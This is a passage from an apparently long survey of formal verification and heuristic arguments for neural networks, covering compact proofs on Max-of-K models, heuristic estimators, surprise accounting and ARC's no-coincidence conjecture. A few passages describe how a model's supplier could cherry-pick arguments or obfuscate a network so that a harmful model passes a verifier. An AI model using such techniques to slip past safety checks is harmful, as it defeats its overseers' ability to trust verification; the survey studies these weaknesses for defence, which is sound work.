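Gross and colleagues argue that a compact proof both requires and provides an understanding of the model. They measure this understanding by counting a proof's "unexplained dimensions", the free values it has to fill in by enumeration. Brute force has 2^30, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof has 2^14, and the shorter ones have 2^12 or 2^13.

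Part of this correlation is built into the measure, since a proof that enumerates fewer values tends to be shorter. Comparing proofs of the same length gives better evidence. Some of the proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models in which the pattern was more dominant. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

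Across all the strategies combined, more understanding was associated with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of a model usually leaves more out. They also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### How small errors add up

Some of the looseness comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quick, but the two minima may require different values of y. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. If g depends mostly on y, the proof can move the average of g over z into the first term, which then contains most of the dependence on y. Without this trick, the subcubic bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

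Errors with no apparent pattern are harder to bound. Suppose a calculation leaves out m small terms, each of size e and with a random sign. Most of them cancel, so their sum is typically about e√m. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is em. For m = 10,000, that is 10,000e instead of 100e. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the terms mostly cancel. Adding up the terms would show this, but the proof was meant to avoid that long computation.

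The attention scores in the Max-of-K models show this happening. They come from multiplying four matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms. The proof calculates the main patterns in the matrices exactly and bounds the effect of the remainder. For a row a and a matrix B, the difference between two entries of the product is

Σₖ aₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

and a cheap upper bound, which does not require multiplying the matrices, is

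Σₖ |aₖ| · (largest difference between two entries in row k of B)

This bound takes every term at its maximum size and with the same sign, so no terms cancel. Applying it at each successive multiplication compounds the looseness.

The table lists bounds on the remainder in the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. The scores of neighbouring integers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the last column gives each bound divided by 7.

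| How the proof bounds the remainder | Largest change in the gap between two scores | In steps between integers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out the matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplying the largest singular values of the four matrices (how far each can stretch a vector) | 43 | 6 |
| Applying the cheap bound at each multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiplying the Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

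The remainder is in fact harmless, but a proof that uses only the bound of 97 cannot show that the model attends most to the largest number unless that number exceeds all smaller ones by at least about 14. Only about 40% of sequences meet this condition. Other worst-case terms lower the guarantee further, and a proof using this bound certifies an accuracy of 29% for this model. The bound of 2,732 is useless because it would require a larger gap than is possible with only 64 integers.

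Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't compound. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

### Modular addition and permutations

The Max-of-K models have no multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the block of ReLU units found in ordinary transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that has an MLP and adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so 60 counts as 1. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies k, but they could describe the MLP only by running it on every input.

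Yip and colleagues found that the sum over the MLP's units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit contributes one rectangle under the curve, and the error of such an approximation depends only on the rectangles' widths and positions and the curve's steepness. The team could therefore bound the error from the weights, in time linear in the number of parameters, without running all 3,481 input pairs. Here the proof does not have to treat the contributions of hundreds of units as arbitrary, because it knows how they fit together. The bounds are modest, though. The paper counts a bound as non-vacuous if the relative error is below 100%.

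In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier research teams had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues' verifier receives the weights and an advice string, π, that encodes an explanation. It builds an idealised network from π and bounds how far the real network can differ from it. The verifier has to be sound for every π, so the bound holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be looser.

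With the team's own explanation, the verifier ran three times faster than brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound with less computation than brute force. Brute force is easy here because there are only 14,400 pairs of permutations, so the result matters mainly as a test of the explanations.

### Language models

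Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task does not scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) therefore describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a second model that learns to rewrite the activations of many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ s · (error before it) + new error

where s is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If s were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would count 1,024 times at the end, even if most of it died out in practice.

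The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the new error at each MLP unit comes from interactions between features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a unit accounted for 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty on interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in the crosscoder's accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in its reconstruction error.

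Researchers often explain part of a layer by studying a simpler replacement network that imitates it, and those explanations are only as good as the imitation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) adapts neural network verifiers to bound the largest difference between the replacement and the original in GPT-2 when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. Both the proven bounds and the differences that attacks found were larger in later layers, so the growth is not just a result of the verifier's bounds being loose.

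Training one replacement network with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90%. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 features most active on the original sentence provably remained among the most active after such changes, possibly because GPT-2 itself is very sensitive to rewording. The verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate set of inputs at each layer. Their guarantees therefore do not combine into one for all of GPT-2, and they concern the replacement networks, not the language model's accuracy.

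### Whether to keep looking for proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must bound every interaction between parts of a network, even those incidental to its behaviour. Suppose one unit in an image model detects curves and passes the result to a second unit. Any proof about the second unit must also show that no third unit cancels the signal.

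More generally, ARC regards proving a lack of structure as the key obstacle. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in the decimal expansion of pi because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured, but nobody has proved it. The outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions look random, but proving that they behave randomly also seems infeasible. If the small errors in a large network cancel for no particular reason, there may be no short proof that they cancel.

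Gross and colleagues reply that proofs are difficult because networks are difficult to understand, so bounds should improve as interpretability does. They regard compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The results on the permutation networks support this use, since the proofs distinguished a more complete explanation from two that had seemed convincing.

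Soundness would matter even more if AI systems wrote the explanations, because a sound verifier would let people use an explanation without trusting its author. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the project, raises the question of how to build a trustworthy automated pipeline for finding explanations.

The disagreement about large models depends on what the unexplained errors are. Better interpretability could tighten the bounds if the errors contain structure that nobody has found yet, but not if they are effectively random. Even then, training might make the errors smaller, as it did for the crosscoders. In the Max-of-K models, the matrices left after removing the main patterns look like noise, which favours ARC's view. ARC also reports that a heuristic estimate for the same model, which approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, came much closer to the true accuracy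 than the compact proofs did.

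## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Compact proofs have to assume the worst about small errors, whereas a heuristic argument treats them as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned like this informally. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether the practice could have rules as precise as those for checking proofs.

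### Primes and powers

Write E[X] for the average value of X. The presumption of independence is a default for two quantities whose relationship is unknown:

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Twin primes are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so we would expect infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved that there are.

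Known relationships between the two events change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Smaller effects in the other direction reduce the overall increase in the estimate to about 30%.

The same reasoning about x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for this relationship between the two numbers. Chance is easier to handle than a missed relationship. For example, the corrected estimate for twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6 pairs, and there are actually four. If the pairs occur independently, the probability of four or more is about 7%.

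Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. To estimate the chance of a solution, fix a and let b run from 1 to a. The sums aⁿ + bⁿ take a different values, all between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. That range contains aⁿ numbers, of which about (2^(1/n) − 1)·a are n-th powers. If the sums and the powers are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

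(2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

For n = 4 this shrinks quickly as a grows, and Christiano and colleagues put the chance that any solution exists at 2.8%. Checking the case a = 6 by hand lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Accounting for the fact that every multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for the uneven spacing of the powers raises it to 1.7%, and considering remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases and finding no solution lowers it to about 0.01%.

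For n = 3, the expected number of matches shrinks only like 1/a, so the total grows without limit. The argument predicts solutions with probability 1, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which should happen about 5% of the time. The reason is that a formula generates every large solution from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

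Such reversals seem to be rare. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Solutions do exist, and the smallest, found in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems that have a Wikipedia page, but they caution against taking this figure too seriously. Without formal rules, they cannot check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

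### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π1, …, πm and returns a best guess for Y, written G(Y | π1, …, πm), even if the set is empty. It accepts multiple arguments because different heuristic arguments can support different estimates, whereas a single valid proof settles a question.

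Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
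- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves the estimate unchanged.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They state the conditions on irrelevance and independence only informally, and they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Even linearity, the second property, rules out some natural candidates. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then returns ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so the true sum is 1. Presuming that A and B are independent gives estimates of ¼ for each product, which add up to 1.

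Random sampling fits the broad definition of an estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want one that uses a quantity's structure. Suppose the quantity is the sum of f(x) over 2^256 inputs, and 1,000 random inputs all give f(x) = 7. Sampling suggests that f is nearly always 7, but a structural estimator corrects only those 1,000 terms and keeps its estimate of the rest until an argument shows why f tends to equal 7. Structural reasoning can also distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, which would take about 2^256 draws by sampling.

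### A dependence that covariance misses

In the two-input network from earlier, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and h1 and h2 are the ReLUs of z1 and z2. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Then h1 and h2 each average 1/3, and by linearity the output y = h1 + h2 averages exactly 2/3. To find the variance of y, we also need E[h1·h2].

Presuming independence gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for the average product of the two units, which is a third more than the true value of 1/12. Both units are active only where x1 exceeds the absolute value of x2. Their product is x1² − x2² there and zero elsewhere, so its average over the whole input square is 1/12.

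The usual measure of dependence is the covariance, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y]. For z1 and z2 it is E[x1²] − E[x2²] = 0, so it doesn't reveal the error. But z1 and z2 are dependent, because |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. If z1 is close to 2, z2 must be close to 0.

Joint cumulants, written κ, can detect such a dependence. The cumulant of one variable is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. Each higher cumulant is whatever part of an average product the lower ones leave unexplained. For three variables,

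E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)E[Z] + κ(X,Z)E[Y] + κ(Y,Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

In general, E[X1·X2⋯Xn] is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. The same variable may appear more than once in the product. If X and Y are independent, every cumulant that contains both of them and no other variable is zero. If X and Y are bounded and dependent, at least one of these cumulants is nonzero, though it may be of high order.

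For z1 and z2, all cumulants of third order are zero by symmetry. At fourth order,

κ(z1,z1,z2,z2) = E[z1²·z2²] − E[z1²]·E[z2²] − 2·E[z1·z2]² = 8/45 − 4/9 − 0 = −4/15

The negative sign means that z2² tends to be small when z1² is large. With Gaussian inputs of equal variance, this cumulant would be zero, z1 and z2 would be independent, and the estimate for E[h1·h2] would be exact.

### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

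Christiano and colleagues describe three estimators for circuits made of additions and multiplications. All three work through the circuit from the inputs to the output, one gate at a time.

Mean propagation keeps only an estimated average for each value. It adds the averages at an addition and multiplies them at a multiplication. If z averages 0, the method estimates that z² also averages 0, however much z varies.

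Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. This gives the correct average for a single product, E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). The covariance between XY and another value Z depends on a three-way relationship, so the method assumes that X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian. Gaussian variables have no cumulants above second order, which leaves

Cov(XY, Z) = E[X]·Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]·Cov(X, Z)

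Cumulant propagation also tracks higher-order cumulants and sets the rest to zero. The table shows the results when the units of the example network square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

| Method | Estimate of E[z1²·z2²] |
|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0 |
| Covariance propagation | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |
| Cumulant propagation to fourth order | 8/45 ≈ 0.178 |
| True value | 8/45 ≈ 0.178 |

ReLUs need an extra rule because they are not made of additions and multiplications. The simplest correction for a pair of ReLUs is κ(z1,z1,z2,z2)/4 times the probability densities of z1 and z2 at zero, where the ReLU bends. Both densities are ½, so the correction is −1/60, which lowers the estimate of E[h1·h2] from 0.111 to 0.094 and removes 60% of the error.

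A circuit with n gates has about n² covariances and far more cumulants of higher order, so tracking them all is impractical for large circuits. An argument π can therefore be a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking more cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but they report no experiments. Later work has improved the algorithm and tested it on neural networks.

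The method has one serious defect, which is that it can estimate a negative average for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the covariance of X with Z is missing from the list, the method sets it to zero and estimates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2

This violates respect for proofs, the only one of the six properties that cumulant propagation lacks. Replacing negative results with zero would discard information and can break linearity. In this example, a better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to correct for missing higher-order cumulants without an exponential slowdown.

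### Surprise accounting

An estimator needs good arguments, so it helps to have a way of scoring them. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures how much of a coincidence a behaviour still seems once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and an event of probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the features of the network that happened to be right for the explanation to work. Without this term, an explanation could list every output and leave none of them surprising.

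ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, the probability of this would be 2^−256. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that such an outrageous coincidence always has a reason.

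| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

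Once the last pattern is included, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so on every input one of them is TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only steps with an obvious benefit would have stopped before finding that explanation.

ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random, negating it to get the other half, and joining the two with an OR gate. This fixes 23 binary choices, which equals the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The same test can apply to a network that has memorised facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has a lower total.

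For a trained network, it is much less clear how to measure an explanation's surprise. Christiano and colleagues earlier used an argument's length as a proxy, but conceded that length does not show which steps are coincidences.

### Errors without a bound

A heuristic estimate has no worst-case error bound and no confidence level. In the example network, y never exceeds 2, but presuming that z1 and z2 are independent gives an estimated probability of 1/24, or about 4%, that it does. This estimate errs on the side of caution, but others understate the risk. Suppose a system fails only if three safety checks all miss the same problem, and each check misses 1% of problems. Presuming independence gives a failure rate of one in a million. If the checks all miss the same problems, the true rate is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

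Adding a correct argument can also make the estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, so that the default estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator.

Someone who selects the arguments can distort the estimate much more. A sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no pattern, is typically within one or two hundred of zero. But a person who computes the terms and presents only the positive ones can push the estimate to about 5,000 without making a false claim.

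Letting an opponent reply does not always help. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so the total is again close to zero. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each. The debater arguing for a high total raises the estimate by 2 per turn, while the opponent lowers it by only 1. With 9,000 terms, the estimate is 3,000 after each has had 3,000 turns. In an infinite version by Christiano and colleagues, the true sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit. They also construct a quantity with proven bounds of −1 and 1 for which new arguments can keep moving the estimate back and forth between those bounds indefinitely.

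This matters if the developer of a model supplies the arguments for its safety. A sound verifier, like the one for the permutation networks, can safely use an explanation from anyone. A heuristic estimator doesn't consider how an argument's author chose it, so it can safely use an untrusted argument only if someone else does. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. If it affected quantities in general, they write, it would call the whole project into question.

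### The attempt to make errors unpredictable

Another difficulty is that the six properties do not specify how to merge several honest arguments into one estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it has already used. If those arguments show that an estimate is probably too low, the estimator should have returned a higher one.

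Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are known, it reaches the true value of 78. At the start, nobody could have predicted the direction of these changes, so the best guess about any later estimate was also 90. In symbols,

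G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's outputs for other quantities do not help to predict the error either.

An estimator might satisfy these equations trivially, by detecting any question about its own future output and returning its current estimate. The equations also give little guidance for building an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

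Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that averages over a distribution of problems instead. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0

An estimate is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X to it cannot reduce its average squared error. For example, let Y = 2c1 + 3c2, where c1 and c2 are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3c2 has the right average, but it is not accurate with respect to c1, because adding 2c1 makes it exact. An estimate that merges several arguments should be accurate with respect to each argument's prediction. Linear regression achieves this if one can calculate how the predictions correlate.

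That calculation can be intractable. The test problem was to find the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. The answer depends only on their covariances and is a sum over all ways of pairing up the variables. With 20 variables, there are 654,729,075 pairings. An argument can cover part of the sum with little computation. For example, if variables pair up only within blocks of four, the product of five short sums covers 243 pairings.

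Merging two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared pairings is #P-hard by encoding a 3-SAT formula in two partial sums. One sum contains a pairing for every assignment of truth values to the variables, and the other contains a pairing for every combination of ways to satisfy the separate clauses. The shared pairings correspond exactly to the satisfying assignments. Counting violations of a network's property is hard for the same reason, so replacing proof with a heuristic argument does not avoid the hardness here.

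They conjecture that no other efficient method can merge such estimates exactly. Sampling pairings to estimate the overlap gives an approximate merge, but this can take exponentially long if the arguments are nearly redundant. It is not known whether some other approximate method is always fast.

The other test problem was the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. Presuming that the rows choose their columns independently gives an estimate based on the row sums. Similar arguments give estimates based on the column sums and on the sum of the whole matrix. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard normal entries, regression merges them into

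row estimate + column estimate − whole-matrix estimate + ½

For the matrix with 3 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else, the merged estimate is 0.31 + 0.31 − 1.36 + 0.5 = −0.24. The actual permanent is 0.31, and the permanent of a matrix with only positive entries cannot be negative. Christiano and colleagues found no principled way to correct the merged estimate. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate always gives a positive result for matrices with only positive entries, and there are good reasons for that formula, but it fails the accuracy condition.

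So the condition excluded a sensible estimate and allowed an impossible one, and even two simple arguments were hard to merge in the Gaussian problem. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the condition is unlikely to be the right way to formalise unpredictable errors, and left open which formalisation is right. They also suggested treating a heuristic argument as a statistical model of a network's internal activations.

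## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A heuristic estimator needs good arguments, which may not always exist. The circuit from ARC's surprise-accounting example outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs because one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. Another circuit might do something just as unlikely without a short explanation. ARC conjectures that this cannot happen, at least for one precisely defined kind of circuit and behaviour.

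### Gowers' principle

The conjecture grew out of Timothy Gowers' proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, the number e^(π√163) is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. Most numbers built from e, π and square roots come nowhere near this close. The reason is that number theorists can write this one as a series that begins 640,320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny.

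Mathematicians also use the principle in reverse. They expect the digits of π to be evenly distributed, for instance, because any bias would need a reason and nobody has found a hint of one. Smaller surprises need no reason. Six consecutive 9s appear within the first thousand digits of π, which would happen in random digits with a probability of about 0.1%. Gowers finds this surprising, but not enough to need an explanation. He also restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements.

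If reasons must be reasonably short proofs, the principle conflicts with complexity theory. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, points out that if NP ≠ coNP, a great many true statements of propositional logic have no short proof in any efficiently checkable format. The principle may therefore be only a rule of thumb, or good reasons may not have to be proofs. DeDeo doubts the second possibility, because mathematicians have little use for a lemma they believe but cannot prove. This objection matters less for neural networks, where a well-supported estimate is useful in itself.

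ARC accepts reasons that are not proofs. Its example is Chebyshev's bias, the observation that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those with remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

### The formal statement

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) replaces "outrageous coincidence" and "reason" with formal definitions. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates each give different outputs for different inputs, so one can run the circuit backwards. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits therefore rearranges the 2^(3n) possible bit strings.

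Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. (This P has nothing to do with the complexity class P.) It has the same form as the safety properties in earlier sections, with a set of inputs and a forbidden set of outputs. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C that satisfies P(C), V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
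- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts C with no π at all.

ARC suggests building the random circuit from n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n bits into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC thinks the details hardly matter as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs thoroughly.

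A commenter on the post noticed, however, that the choice of gates can matter. The Toffoli gate flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1, so a circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros string to itself. If only Toffoli gates were allowed, P(C) would be false for every circuit, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

### How unlikely the property is

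Suppose C were a completely random rearrangement of the bit strings. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. The output of each one ends in n zeros with probability 2^−n, which makes the expected number of violations 2^n. The outputs are almost independent, so the chance of no violation at all is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, this is about 10^−445.

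Actual circuits satisfy P(C) more often than that, because some have an obvious structure that guarantees it. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns the n final zeros into n ones. The conjecture is about whether every circuit that satisfies P(C) has such a structure.

That requires more than a low probability for each circuit, since a large enough collection of circuits will contain some lucky ones. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should come true for no reason. By the same reasoning, n = 10 is too small for ARC's argument. A random circuit of that size has 1,000 gates, and there are more than 2^15,000 ways to choose their types, far more than enough to produce lucky circuits when each has a chance of about 2^−1,480.

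But the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20 there are at most about 2^231,000 circuits, and the chance is about 2^−1,513,000. We should therefore expect no circuit of this size to satisfy P(C) by luck, and any that satisfies it presumably does so because of its structure.

### Formulations that ARC dropped

ARC first tried a simpler setting, counting triangles in random graphs. The principle held there, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. ARC then moved on to circuits with n input bits and one output bit, where the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1.

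This version failed for two reasons. First, ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions, because their gates lose information. In some of the most natural distributions, such as those over circuits with many layers, most circuits output the same bit on every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is unsurprising. Second, the verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if the output was 1 every time. It would accept every circuit with the property and almost no circuit that behaved like a random function, so the conjecture would be true even if the advice explained nothing about the circuit's structure.

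Next, ARC considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting n zeros. Sampling no longer works, because typically only a 2^−n fraction of inputs violate the property, and a few random inputs will miss them. But ordinary random circuits still lose information, so ARC settled on reversible circuits, whose gates lose none. ARC would revise the statement again if a clever sampling method made the current version trivial too.

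### The link to NP and coNP

Deciding whether P(C) holds is in coNP, since a single violating input refutes it. It is also coNP-hard, and ARC argues for this in a footnote. Take any circuit F with n input bits and one output bit. Split the 3n bits of a new circuit into blocks x, y and z, and let the new circuit

- leave (x, y, z) unchanged if F(x) = 1;
- flip every bit of z if F(x) = 0.

Applying this rule twice restores the original string, so it is reversible. If z starts as n zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) = 1. P is therefore violated if and only if some x makes F output 1, so P holds if and only if F is unsatisfiable. The footnote says *satisfiable* instead. This must be a slip, because the coNP-hardness depends on unsatisfiability, and confirming that a circuit is unsatisfiable is the standard coNP-complete problem.

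The footnote also leaves out how to build the new circuit from small reversible gates. Evaluating F takes scratch space, which normally has to start at zero. P concerns only inputs that end in n zeros, so those zeros can serve as scratch space if n is larger than the number of gates in F. The circuit evaluates F there, records a 1 in an unused bit if F(x) = 0, and then runs the evaluation backwards to erase everything else. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proves that a related problem, deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same function on all inputs, is hard even without any bits known to start at zero.

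Suppose the conjecture's 99% requirement were strengthened so that V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false. V would then accept exactly the circuits that satisfy P(C), and the advice would be a short certificate for a coNP-hard problem, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier exists. ARC therefore describes its conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP.

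ARC's researchers nevertheless believe that NP ≠ coNP. They think the remaining 1% matters because nearly all random circuits look random in every respect one might test. V can accept any circuit whose structure might lead to P(C), without establishing whether it does.

The conjecture would be hard to refute, because it is true if NP = coNP, so a disproof would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. A disproof that assumes some other unproved conjecture might be more realistic. ARC doesn't expect a proof either. It suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit satisfies P(C) by chance. ARC still hopes to find a specific verifier that probably works.

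### How little acceptance proves

In the terms of earlier sections, V is complete but not sound. Every circuit that satisfies P(C) has advice that V accepts, but some circuits that violate P(C) may also have such advice.

ARC gives an example in which such errors are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether an output ends in n zeros then depends only on the last 2n input bits. If the final n of these are zero, only 2^n possibilities remain, each with a 2^−n chance of a violation. The expected number of violations is 1, and the chance of none is

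(1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

About 37% of these circuits satisfy P(C), and V has to accept all of them. Apart from satisfying P(C) by chance, they differ from ordinary random circuits only in leaving n bits unchanged. V therefore has to accept them on that basis, so it will also accept the other 63%, which violate P(C). This is consistent with the 99% requirement, because a random circuit almost never leaves n bits unchanged.

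For random circuits, acceptance can be even weaker evidence of P(C). V may accept up to 1% of them, although a far smaller share satisfy P(C), so nearly all accepted random circuits could be false positives. If a circuit has no acceptable advice, P(C) is certainly false, but failing to find such advice doesn't prove that none exists, because there are exponentially many strings to rule out.

The conjecture also covers only the existence of advice, not how to find it. The 99% applies to circuits drawn at random, but an adversary can choose a circuit from the other 1%, for instance by leaving n bits alone and planting a single violation in the rest. A supplier who wanted a harmful network to pass could try something similar, or could obfuscate the network's structure (see the later section on obfuscation).

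### Raising the 99%

De Bona showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) how to reduce the verifier's errors, given an extra assumption.

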